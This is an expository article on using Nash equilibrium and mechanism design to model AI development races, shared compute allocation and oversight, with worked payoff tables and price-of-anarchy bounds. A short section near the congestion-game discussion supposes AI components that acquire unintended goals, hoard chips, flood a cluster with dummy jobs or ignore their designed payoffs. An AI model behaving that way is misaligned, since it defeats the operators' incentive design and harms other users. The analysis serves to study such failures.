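# Nash equilibrium as a model for allocating and governing AI: its uses, its limits and the alternatives from mechanism design

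## What a Nash equilibrium is and what it assumes

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a combination of strategies, one per participant, from which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The mathematician John Nash proposed it while he was a graduate student at Princeton. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) takes about one page to define the concept and prove that a very broad class of games has an equilibrium. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) develops the theory at length.

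Earlier work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt mostly with two-person zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Nash's definition covers any number of players, whose interests may conflict fully, partly or not at all. It therefore applies to two rival AI developers, a regulator and the firm it inspects, or several programs drawing on one pool of chips.

### A game between two developers

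A game consists of a set of players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of strategies. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, are each about to finish a new model, and each can either test it thoroughly before release or rush it out. In this example, with invented payoffs, each gets 3 if both test. If both rush, each gets 1, because the products are shoddy and neither has a lead. If only one rushes, it wins the market and gets 4, while the other gets 0. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

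| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against what the others do. If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. Rushing is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning it is a best response whatever the others do. The game is symmetric, so rushing is also dominant for B.

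A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. In symbols, the combination s* is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ,

`uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ)`

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff, the first entry in the brackets is player i's own strategy, and the subscript −i stands for everyone else. The left side is what the player gets by keeping its strategy, and the right side is what it gets by switching while the others keep theirs. When both developers rush, A gets 1 and would get 0 by testing, so the inequality holds for A, and likewise for B. In each of the other three cells, it fails for at least one developer. If both test, either developer gains 1 by rushing instead, and if only one rushes, the other gains 1 by rushing too.

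This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is about as old as Nash's concept. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, trace it to an experiment that the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation in January 1950 to show that the equilibrium need not predict behaviour well. Nash's thesis adviser, Albert Tucker, saw their payoffs on a blackboard and made up the story about two prisoners. An example in Nash's 1951 paper has the same structure without the story. Each player gets 1 if both pick their first strategy and −1 if both pick their second. If one picks the second and the other picks the first, the one who picked the second wins 10 and the other loses 10.

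The example also shows that an equilibrium need not be efficient. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome makes some player better off without making another worse off. Of the four cells in the developers' game, mutual rushing is the only one that is not Pareto-efficient, because both developers would prefer mutual testing. It is still an equilibrium because the equilibrium inequality considers only one player's change at a time, and moving to mutual testing requires both to change. The usual measure of how much a group loses in this way is the price of anarchy, the ratio of the total cost of the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost.

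Dominance also differs from equilibrium, although here both lead to the same cell. A player with a dominant strategy can ignore what the others will do. In most games no such strategy exists, so a player's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

### Mixed strategies and Nash's theorem

A mixed strategy assigns a fixed probability to each action. Suppose B tests with probability p. A's expected payoff is 3p from testing and 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1 from rushing. Rushing yields 1 more at every value of p, so neither developer gains by randomizing.

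Other games have no equilibrium without it. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, work through this one, where the row player wants the two choices to line up and the column player wants them not to:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In every cell, one of the two players would gain by switching actions. If the column player chooses left with probability y, the row player expects 2y from top and 1 − y from bottom, which are equal when y is 1/3. By the same reasoning, the column player is indifferent when the row player chooses top half the time. These two mixtures form the game's only equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 2/3 for the row player and 1/2 for the column player. In any equilibrium, every action a player uses with positive probability must give that player the same expected payoff, and no unused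 action may give more. The row player's probabilities therefore depend on the column player's payoffs, and vice versa.

Nash's theorem states that every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players who each have finitely many actions, has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. In outline, the 1951 proof starts with any combination of mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities toward the actions that would do better than the player's current mix. Because this adjustment is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one combination unchanged. Such a combination is an equilibrium because no player can gain by switching to another action. Every player uses some action that does no better than the player's average payoff, and the probability of that action would shrink if any other action offered a gain.

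The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is unique. Nash had already noted in 1950 that a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-person zero-sum game, but can differ between equilibria in other games. The adjustment in the proof is a mathematical device, with no claim that players behave that way. The guarantee can fail when players have infinitely many choices. If two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, there is no equilibrium, because whoever loses could have named a larger one.

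### Advice, prediction and design

Holt and Roth point out that people use the same definition for several purposes. Three of these matter for governing AI, and the argument for using it for one purpose gives little support for using it for the others.

The case for recommending an equilibrium is strongest when an adviser speaks to all the players together, because under any other set of recommendations at least one player would do better by ignoring the advice if the rest followed it. The case is weaker when advising a single player, who first needs evidence about what the opponents will do. Suppose the row player in Hillas and Kohlberg's game has reason to think that the column player will choose left half the time rather than a third of the time. Top then pays 1 on average, and the equilibrium mixture pays only 3/4. Even if the column player does follow the equilibrium, top and bottom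 pay the same on average, so the equilibrium gives the row player no reason to prefer either, as Hillas and Kohlberg observe.

An analyst may instead use the equilibrium as a forecast, but then needs some reason to think the players will reach it. They might reason their way to it, or they might play often enough to adjust to one another. Biologists apply the second explanation to animals, without assuming rationality. The experimental results that Holt and Roth describe are mixed. In some games behaviour converges on the equilibrium quickly, usually after a period in which it does not conform, and in others the equilibrium remains a poor predictor. People in prisoner's dilemma experiments often manage some cooperation, but it is hard to sustain, as the equilibrium suggests. In games played only once, as many military and political conflicts are, players have no history to learn from and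 must rely on introspection.

The remaining use of Nash equilibrium is in setting rules. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that chooses the rules of a game so that its equilibria have the properties the designer wants. Holt and Roth give the example of the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to hospital posts. Roth and a colleague designed its current algorithm so that applicants do best by listing their true preferences, however other applicants rank the posts. Listing true preferences is therefore close to a dominant strategy, so the designer doesn't have to guess what applicants believe about one another. In the market for clerks to federal appellate judges, by contrast, judges hired earlier and earlier to get ahead of rivals. The judges agreed to a one-year moratorium, but Holt and Roth predicted that it would not be enough because it left the incentives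 much as they were. A designer needs authority over the rules and a good model of the participants' options and incentives. A designer with both can publish the rules and explain to participants why following them is in their interest, which an outside forecaster cannot do.

### What a prediction has to assume

Forecasting is the most demanding of the three uses, and for a game played once it rests on four assumptions.

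The payoffs have to be right, and the players have to know enough of them. If fear of an accident lowers the payoff from rushing alone from 4 to 2, testing becomes the best response to testing, and mutual testing becomes a second equilibrium alongside mutual rushing. The model then no longer predicts only mutual rushing, and it leaves open which equilibrium the developers will reach. *Concerns Regarding Game Theory* (LaValle, 2020), part of a text on planning for robots, counts the need to know the other players' costs among the theory's most basic limitations. Modelling the uncertainty helps, but it can lead to a regress in which a player is unsure of its rival's payoffs, unsure whether the rival knows its own, and so on.

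The list of options has to be complete. If a developer can run a cursory test and report a thorough one, it is playing a different game from the one in the table, which omits that option.

Nash assumed that participants choose independently, each acting "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". If the two developers can sign a legally enforceable contract to test, the model has to include signing it as another option, and this changes the equilibria.

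Finally, the players must hold correct beliefs about what the others will do. This is the easiest of the four assumptions to overlook. The prisoner's dilemma is a misleading introduction to Nash equilibrium in this respect, because a developer with a dominant strategy does not need any such beliefs.

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out what knowledge would lead players to a Nash equilibrium. They call a player rational if it maximizes its expected payoff given its beliefs, and they take knowing something to mean assigning it probability 1. They first observe that if every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. This nearly restates the definition, but it shows that the demanding assumption is knowledge of the others' choices.

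Aumann and Brandenburger's main results weaken this assumption by allowing players to be uncertain about one another's actions. Each player chooses a definite action, and a mixed strategy describes another player's beliefs about that choice, which they call a conjecture. For two players, they prove that if each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose A thinks B might choose a particular action. Since A knows B's payoffs and conjecture and knows that B is rational, that action must be a best response to B's conjecture about A. The same holds with the roles reversed, so each conjecture gives positive probability only to best responses, as a mixed equilibrium requires.

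Games with three or more players need stronger assumptions. The players must share a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because their information differs, and their conjectures must be common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. An example from Aumann and Brandenburger shows why common knowledge is needed. Two players each show heads or tails, one winning if the coins match and the other if they differ. A third player can take a sure 2 or a gamble that pays 3 on a match and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, the first two randomize evenly and independently, so the gamble is worth 1.5 and the third player takes the 2. Aumann and Brandenburger construct beliefs under which the third player thinks a match has probability 3/4, so the gamble is worth 2.25 and the player takes it. The players are all rational, share a prior and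 know one another's conjectures, but those conjectures are not common knowledge and do not form an equilibrium.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and players who know very little can also reach an equilibrium by accident. Still, an analyst who wants a reason to expect equilibrium play has to explain where the players' beliefs about each other come from. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics about customers. Two laboratories in a one-time contest have no such statistics about each other. The survey *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* ends by expressing dissatisfaction with epistemic justifications of this sort, partly because of doubts about the common prior.

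Rationality alone does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently showed that the players' rationality and their information about the game imply only that each player chooses a strategy they call rationalizable. These are the strategies left after repeatedly deleting any that is not a best response to some belief about the others' remaining strategies. In the developers' game only rushing is left, so the forecast there requires only that players are rational and know their own payoffs. In Hillas and Kohlberg's game no strategy is deleted. The row player's best response is top if it expects left and bottom if it expects right, while the column player's is left if it expects bottom and right if it expects top. The row player can therefore choose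 top because it expects left, and expect left because it thinks the column player expects bottom. Similar chains of beliefs support every other strategy, so any of the four cells can result.

Bernheim gives an example of a game whose only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. Each player also has two other rationalizable strategies. If both players use only those and outguess each other equally often, they average 3.5 each, so rational players might reasonably prefer not to reach the equilibrium.

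Bernheim accepts that when rationality alone does not lead players to an equilibrium, a shared convention or a non-binding agreement made beforehand can, provided that what they agree on is an equilibrium. In the developers' original game, a mutual pledge to test is not an equilibrium, because each developer has a reason to break it even if it trusts the other to keep it. Conventions also fail when there are several equilibria and no obvious favourite. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* records two opposing criticisms of Nash's concept. Bernheim and Pearce argue that it excludes conduct that rational players might choose, while other theorists object that it admits plans no sensible group would settle on.

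How realistic these assumptions are depends on the case. AI components that share compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, interact many times a day under rules and payoffs that an engineer can often write down, so they may reach an equilibrium through repeated adjustment, without the shared knowledge that the theorems assume. Overseers who check AI systems or their developers face an opponent who gains by guessing where the next check will fall, and they may not know that opponent's payoffs or options. Developers who race one another make a few large decisions, with little history to learn from and good reasons to keep their plans secret.

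## Sharing compute: how much selfish equilibria waste

Programs that share a pool of chips slow each other down, and a program that minimizes only its own delay ignores the delay it causes the others. In standard models of shared machines, game theorists can prove that an equilibrium exists and that its total delay is at most a known multiple of the lowest possible.

### Congestion games

A congestion game has a set of resources, such as machines or network links, and a set of players who each choose which resources to use. The delay on a resource depends only on how many players use it, and each player tries to minimize its total delay across the resources it chooses. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every congestion game has at least one pure equilibrium, in which no player randomizes. Nash's theorem guarantees only an equilibrium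 that may be mixed. A pure equilibrium is easier for an engineer to use because it assigns each job to specific machines.

Suppose 100 users each run one job on either a private cluster, where a job always takes 1 hour, or a shared cluster, where a job's time in hours equals the fraction of the 100 jobs running there. If 60 jobs use the shared cluster, each takes 0.6 hours. A user on the private cluster gains by moving as long as the shared cluster would still take less than 1 hour after the move, so users keep moving until at least 99 jobs are on the shared cluster. The last user's job takes 1 hour on either cluster. In the worst equilibrium that user moves too, and all 100 jobs take an hour, as they would if the shared cluster did not exist.

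With k jobs in the shared cluster, total delay is k²/100 + (100 − k), which is lowest at k = 50. The 50 jobs in the shared cluster then take half an hour each and the other 50 take an hour, for a total of 75 hours and an average of 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 100/75, or 4/3. Nobody is worse off at the even split than at the equilibrium, but the split does not last because jobs in the private cluster gain by moving. A job that moves cuts its own delay from 1 hour to 0.51 and adds 0.01 hours to each of the 50 jobs already in the shared cluster. The others lose 0.50 hours in total and the job gains 0.49, but only the gain affects where it runs.

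The existence proof uses a potential function, a single number for each arrangement of players that changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever that player alone moves. For a congestion game it is

`Φ = Σᵣ [dᵣ(1) + dᵣ(2) + … + dᵣ(nᵣ)]`

where nᵣ is the number of players on resource r and dᵣ(j) is the delay there when j players use it. When a job leaves one cluster for another, the last term in the old cluster's sum disappears, and that term is the delay the job was suffering. A new term appears in the other cluster's sum, equal to the delay the job now suffers. The change in Φ is therefore the change in the job's own delay. An arrangement with the lowest possible Φ must be an equilibrium, because any profitable move would lower Φ further.

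The same argument shows that jobs can reach an equilibrium by moving one at a time. Every profitable move lowers Φ and there are finitely many arrangements, so the jobs must eventually stop moving, and they can only stop at an equilibrium. Jobs that all move at once are not guaranteed to reach one, since they may crowd into one cluster together and then leave it together. The proof also assumes that each job adds the same amount to the congestion and is delayed equally by it. If jobs differ in size and in how well each cluster suits them, a pure equilibrium may not exist.

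In the two-cluster example, the jobs' selfish choices together minimize Φ rather than total delay. Φ is lowest when 99 or 100 jobs use the shared cluster, while total delay is lowest when 50 do.

### How bad the equilibrium can be

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that total delay at equilibrium can reach 4/3 of the minimum but never exceed it, however large or complicated the network. The result holds when each user is a negligible part of the traffic and the delay on each link is linear, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the traffic on it.

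Roughgarden and Tardos's proof sends the traffic in two halves. In the two-cluster example, count all the jobs together as 1 unit of traffic, so the equilibrium, with every job in the shared cluster, has a total delay of 1. If only half the traffic is sent there, each job has a delay of 1/2, and the total is 1/4. Roughgarden and Tardos show that, with linear delays, halving an equilibrium always gives the best arrangement for half the traffic, and that its total delay is at least a quarter of the original. They also show that each job added after that increases the total delay by at least as much as a job's delay at equilibrium. In the example, a job added to the half-full shared cluster has a delay of 1/2 and adds another 1/2 to the combined delay of the jobs already there, which together equal the equilibrium delay of 1. The second half of the traffic therefore adds at least 1/2, so any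 arrangement of the full traffic has a total delay of at least 1/4 + 1/2, or 3/4 of the equilibrium total.

The restriction to linear delays matters in practice, because many queues slow down gently until they are nearly full and then very sharply. If the shared cluster's delay is x¹⁰ instead of x, where x is the fraction of jobs using it, every job still goes there at equilibrium and the average delay is still 1 hour. The best arrangement now sends about 79 per cent of jobs to the shared cluster and averages only 0.28 hours, so the ratio is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises. Roughgarden and Tardos prove a different kind of guarantee that covers such cases. As long as delays vary continuously and never fall as traffic rises, total delay at equilibrium is no higher than perfect coordination would achieve with twice the traffic.

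Adding hardware can even slow every job down. Suppose each job has two steps, and each step has a fixed cluster, which takes an hour, and a congestible one, whose delay in hours equals the fraction of jobs using it. The data links allow only two routes, congestible then fixed or fixed then congestible. Half the jobs take each route, and every job takes 1.5 hours. An engineer then adds an instant link that lets jobs use the congestible clusters for both steps. Since those clusters never take longer than an hour, every job switches to them and now takes 2 hours. This is Braess's paradox, and the ratio of 2 to 1.5 is again 4/3.

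With a few large users, each one's choice noticeably changes the delays, and the bound is weaker. Koutsoupias and Christodoulou proved in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games* that with finitely many users and linear delays, the total delay in the worst pure equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the minimum. Three jobs on six machines can reach this bound. Each job can follow a short plan or a long one, and each machine's delay equals the number of jobs using it.

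| | Short plan | Long plan |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| Job 2 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
| Job 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three follow their short plans, no machine has more than one job and each job's cost is 2. If all three follow their long plans, each A machine has two jobs and each B machine has one, so each job's cost is 5. This is also an equilibrium, because a job that went back to its short plan alone would be the third on its A machine and the second on its B machine, and its cost would still be 3 + 2 = 5.

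The proof of the 5/2 bound uses the fact that, at an equilibrium, no job gains by switching to the plan it would follow in the best arrangement. Suppose each machine's delay equals the number of jobs using it, and a given machine has b jobs at equilibrium and a jobs in the best arrangement. The total delay over all machines is then the sum of b² at equilibrium and the sum of a² in the best arrangement. A job that switched to a plan using this machine would face a delay of at most b + 1 there. Adding up over all jobs, the equilibrium total is at most the sum of a(b + 1) over the machines. For whole numbers, a(b + 1) is never more than b²/3 + 5a²/3. The equilibrium total is therefore at most a third of itself plus 5/3 of the minimum, so it is at most 5/2 of the minimum.

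An operator who can suggest an arrangement but cannot enforce it will care more about the best equilibrium than the worst. The price of stability is the ratio of the total delay in the best equilibrium to the lowest possible total delay. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, show that it is at most 1.6 in linear congestion games and can be as high as about 1.577. In the example with three jobs, the short plans are also an equilibrium, so the operator can remove the whole loss by suggesting them as the starting point. In the example with two clusters, the best equilibrium has 99 jobs in the shared cluster and a total delay of 99.01 hours, so advice is nearly useless and the operator has to change the incentives.

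### Bidding for shares

In a congestion game, everyone who uses a machine gets the same service, however much their job is worth. Proportional-share bidding lets users express how much they want a machine. Each user bids on each machine and gets a share of it equal to their bid divided by the total bids on that machine. Users see the totals and revise their bids until nobody wants to change. If one team bids 30 credits and another bids 10, they get 3/4 and 1/4 of the machine. If the second team triples its bid, its share only doubles, to 1/2, because its own bid raises the total.

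The efficiency of this rule depends on what the bidders' money is worth to them. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (2004), Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved that when users pay what they bid and could spend the money elsewhere, the equilibrium achieves at least 75 per cent of the greatest possible total value. The proof assumes that no user has increasing returns to a larger share, so it does not cover a training run that is useless below some minimum number of chips.

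An example with one large user and many tiny ones shows where the 75 per cent comes from. Suppose the large user values the whole machine at 1, the tiny users value it at 1/2, and a share of the machine is worth a proportional amount. The best allocation gives everything to the large user, for a total value of 1. At equilibrium, the large user bids 1/4 and the tiny users together bid 1/4, so the machine is split evenly and the total value is 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4. The large user stops at 1/4 because each further increase in its bid buys a smaller addition to its share, and beyond that point the extra share is worth less than the extra money.

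Inside a company or a research consortium, teams are more likely to hold a fixed budget of credits that are worthless elsewhere. Feldman, Lai and Zhang analysed this version in *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*. A user has no reason to save credits, so it only has to decide how to divide them among the machines. The best division makes the last credit spent on each machine equally valuable. Suppose others have bid 1 credit on one machine and 4 on an equally good one, and a user has 4 credits to spend. Bidding all 4 on the first machine gets the user 4/5 of it. Bidding 2 on each gets 2/3 of the first and 1/3 of the second, which add up to a whole machine.

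An equilibrium does not always exist here. If only one user wants a certain machine, any positive bid wins all of it. That user would always rather bid a little less and spend the difference elsewhere, but a bid of zero wins nothing. Feldman and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists if at least two users want each machine, though there may be more than one equilibrium.

With two users who have equal budgets and value the full set of machines equally, the equilibrium achieves at least 3/4 of the best total value, but with m users the guarantee falls in proportion to 1/√m. In their example with 10 machines, 10 specialists each want only one machine, a different one for each, and 100 generalists like all the machines equally. Giving each machine to its specialist produces a total value of 10. At equilibrium, the generalists spread their credits evenly, so each specialist gets only 1/11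 of its machine. The total value is about 1.8, or 18 per cent of the best.

Feldman and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 machines and 5 to 250 users with randomly drawn preferences, and the results were far better than the worst case. When users repeatedly chose their best bids, the system settled within about five rounds, at an equilibrium that achieved about 90 per cent of the highest possible total value. The worst-off user got at least 0.65 times as much value as the best-off user. There was also little envy, as users valued their own shares at no less than 0.97 times the value they placed on any other user's share. The allocation with the highest total value did badly on both measures of fairness because it left some users with nothing.

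These figures are encouraging, but they come from users who all bid by the same method and whose benefit rises in proportion to their share. Feldman and colleagues note that their game is neither a congestion game nor a potential game, so the argument that players who change their bids one at a time must eventually stop does not apply. Some simulations in which each user could use only a few machines never settled. With a limit of 5 machines per user, this happened when there were 20 to 40 users, or between one and two competitors per machine, so that one user's change of bid could upset another's plans. Total value stayed high even then, but the fairness measures fell. The method also doesn't let users bid for several machines as a package. Auctions can allow that, but the computation is much harder.

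### Writing the components' payoffs

The operator of a shared cluster has to take its users' aims as given, but an engineer who builds a system's components can also choose their objectives. Jason Marden and Jeff Shamma describe this approach in *Game Theory and Distributed Control* (2015). The engineer treats the components as players and gives them payoffs that make the equilibria good for the whole system. The engineer also chooses the rule by which components adjust their behaviour, so that they reach an equilibrium using only local information.

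A standard way to write such payoffs is the difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed in work including *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001). It pays each component the difference its presence makes to the whole:

`Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)`

Here G measures the system's performance, z is what all the components do, and z₋ᵢ is the same with component i removed. The second term does not depend on what component i does, so any change in its behaviour changes its reward and G by the same amount. That makes G a potential function. Components that raise their own rewards one at a time therefore also raise G, and the arrangement with the highest G is always an equilibrium.

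In the example with 100 jobs, let G be minus the total delay. A job in the private cluster adds 1 hour to the total, so its reward is −1. If k jobs are in the shared cluster, removing one reduces the total delay there from k²/100 to (k − 1)²/100, so its reward is −(2k − 1)/100. With 50 jobs in the shared cluster, each one's reward is −0.99, which reflects its own delay of 0.50 hours and the 0.49 hours it adds to the other 49. Moving to the private cluster would lower a job's reward from −0.99 to −1, and moving to the shared cluster would lower it from −1 to −1.01. No job gains by moving, so the even split is now the equilibrium, although selfish jobs would have abandoned it.

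Rewarding every component with G itself would also make the best arrangement an equilibrium. But then each component's reward would vary with the choices of the other 99, and a component that learns by trial and error would struggle to pick out the effect of its own choice. The difference reward removes much of that noise.

The principle appears in earlier work on road traffic, cited by Roughgarden and Tardos, which showed that the best traffic pattern becomes an equilibrium if each user is charged for the delay it adds to other users' journeys. In the shared cluster, a job's own delay is x and the charge is another x, so jobs stop arriving when 2x reaches 1, at x = 1/2. A paying customer's job there now takes half an hour, but the customer also pays a charge equivalent to another half hour, so it is no better off than before unless the operator gives the money back. For a software component,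 the charge is only a number in its reward, and nobody has to pay it.

Difference rewards do not rule out bad equilibria. Suppose two components produce 10 if both work on a joint task, 1 each if both work separately, and only 1 in total if just one works on the joint task. When both work separately, G is 2. Either one would reduce G to 1 by switching alone, so neither switches, and the system stays at a fifth of the best result. The engineer must also calculate how the system would have performed without a given component. This is easy for a queue with a known formula, but much harder when the other components would have behaved differently in its absence.

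### Fairness, disasters and unintended goals

These bounds all concern totals or averages, which can hide harm to individual users. Koutsoupias and Christodoulou show that the worst-off user's cost can be higher at equilibrium than in the best arrangement by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of users. One version of their example has 91 jobs. The first job must use ten particular machines. Each of the other 90 can use either ten machines of its own or one of the first job's machines, and has a cost of 10 either way. If they all choose the first job's machines, nine to each, the first job's cost rises from 10 to 100, but the average cost rises by only about 10 per cent. A fair-share rule that guaranteed each job a minimum allocation would limit the damage.

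Total delay is also a poor measure when lateness can cause a disaster. Suppose one of the jobs in the two-cluster example is a safety check that must finish within 40 minutes to stop an AI agent from taking a harmful action. At the best split, a check in the shared cluster finishes in 30 minutes. At the selfish equilibrium, it takes an hour and is always too late to stop the action, even though average delay is only a third higher. The 4/3 bound does not cover this loss, because harm that jumps at a deadline is not linear in delay.

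Roughgarden and Tardos assume that users are "selfish (but not malicious)". Suppose a malicious component sends 100 dummy jobs to the shared cluster to slow the others. The delay there rises above 1 hour, so every genuine job moves to the private cluster.

A component can behave like this even without a hostile designer. An engineer can train a learning system on a difference reward, but the goal the system acquires may differ from that reward. If a component values holding chips for its own sake, the equilibrium of the designed game no longer describes what it will do. Milder failures may add little to the total delay. If 60 of the 100 jobs ignore the delay they cause and crowd into the shared cluster while the other 40 stay in the private one, total delay rises only from 75 hours to 76. But the 60 selfish jobs take 0.6 hours each, while the 40 that follow the design take a full hour. If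 the operator keeps whichever components finish fastest, it will select for the ones that ignore the payoff it wrote.

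## Several equilibria at once: the race between AI developers

The example of three jobs on six machines had a good equilibrium and a bad one, and an operator could bring about the good one by suggesting it as the starting point. AI developers racing one another have no such operator. When their game has several equilibria, Nash's definition does not determine which one they will reach, which game theorists call the equilibrium selection problem. This gap is serious in a race because the developers can be moving at a safe pace in one equilibrium and at a pace likely to end in disaster in another.

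### When testing is a gamble

Suppose the two developers can each test a new model or rush it out, and a rushed release can cause an accident that hurts both. If one or both rush, each developer loses the same amount, c, on average.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | −c, 4 − c |
| A rushes | 4 − c, −c | 1 − c, 1 − c |

If c is below 1, rushing is still dominant and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 1, testing is the best response to testing, because 3 is more than 4 − c. Rushing is still the best response to rushing, so the game has one equilibrium where both developers test and another where both rush. Theorists call such a game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who need one another to catch a stag, though any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

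Suppose c is 1.5. Each developer gets 3 if both test and −0.5 if both rush, so both prefer to test together. But A gets −1.5 if it tests and B rushes. If A thinks B will test with probability p, A expects 4.5p − 1.5 from testing and 3p − 0.5 from rushing, so testing is better only if p is more than 2/3. For any c above 1, this threshold is 1/c.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to choose between such equilibria. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff against a rival who is equally likely to choose either action. When c is 1.5, mutual rushing is risk-dominant, even though mutual testing gives both developers a higher payoff. Once c exceeds 2, mutual testing both gives the higher payoff and is risk-dominant. Risk dominance is a conjecture about how people act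 under uncertainty, and Nash's definition of equilibrium does not require it.

Talking beforehand may not remove the doubt, because a developer that intends to rush still gains 3 if its rival tests, and so has reason to promise to test.

### Punishing a rival that rushes

Developers release one model after another, so each can respond to what the other did last time. The original game, without the accident, can represent this if the developers play it repeatedly. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round.

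A developer that follows a grim trigger tests until someone rushes, then rushes in every later round. If both follow it, each gets 3 a round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). A developer that rushes instead gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Testing is at least as good whenever δ is 1/3 or more. Mutual testing can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game, although it is not an equilibrium of a single round.

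This works only if the threat is credible, which requires the strategies to form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They must remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which a developer has broken the arrangement. The grim trigger meets this condition because rushing for ever is the best response to a rival that will rush for ever. A threat is not credible if carrying it out would hurt the punisher more than ignoring the violation.

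Repetition makes restraint possible, but it also worsens the selection problem because it allows many other equilibria. Rushing in every round, for example, is also subgame-perfect. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any achievable average payoffs that give each player more than it can guarantee itself. A developer here can guarantee itself 1 by always rushing. Suppose both test for three rounds and A alone rushes in the fourth, and they keep repeating this cycle. A averages 3.25 and B averages 2.25, both above 1, so they can sustain this pattern in equilibrium too if both are patient enough.

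Some features of an AI race weaken the punishment. If a developer can win the race by rushing for one round, its rival has no later round in which to punish it. If both developers know which round is the last, they will rush in that round, so they have no reason to hold back in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Secrecy delays the punishment. If a developer can rush for k rounds before its rival notices, testing is worthwhile only when δ to the power k is at least 1/3. When δ is 0.9, this allows at most ten rounds of secrecy.

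### Racing and pacing in one model

Developers also choose how fast to go, and the danger depends on how far they are ahead of safety work. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this as a game in which two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of research on making AI systems safe, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

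There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time. Its hazard, meaning its probability per unit of time, never falls as the frontier pulls further ahead. Until then firm i earns profit at the rate

`exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)`

where Aᵢ is its own capability, Aⱼ is its rival's, and α is larger than β. At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profit grow at rate α, and its rival's progress shrinks it at rate β. Firms discount future profit at rate r. They pay nothing for development, and they ignore whatever a disaster would cost everyone else.

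Suppose the firms are tied at the threshold. They can pace, advancing at speed g and never facing danger, or they can race. Profits grow at g(α − β) if both pace and at α − β if both race, so pacing lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β). Fudenberg and Koh compare this loss with the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the true, changing rate does. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, because either firm can race for ever, set the frontier itself, and earn at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does.

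If its rival is certain to race, however, a leader at the threshold gives up only (1 − g)α of growth in its own profit by slowing from 1 to g. The rival's progress erodes that profit at rate β whether or not the leader slows, so β does not affect the choice. Racing therefore remains the best response to racing until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

| Effective hazard | Always racing | Pacing |
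|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| Between the two cutoffs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The middle zone has width (1 − g)β. It exists because each firm's progress harms the other, and it widens as that harm grows.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The hazard lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. A profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate x is worth 1/(r − x). For tied firms, pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4 and racing 1/2.9 = 0.3448.

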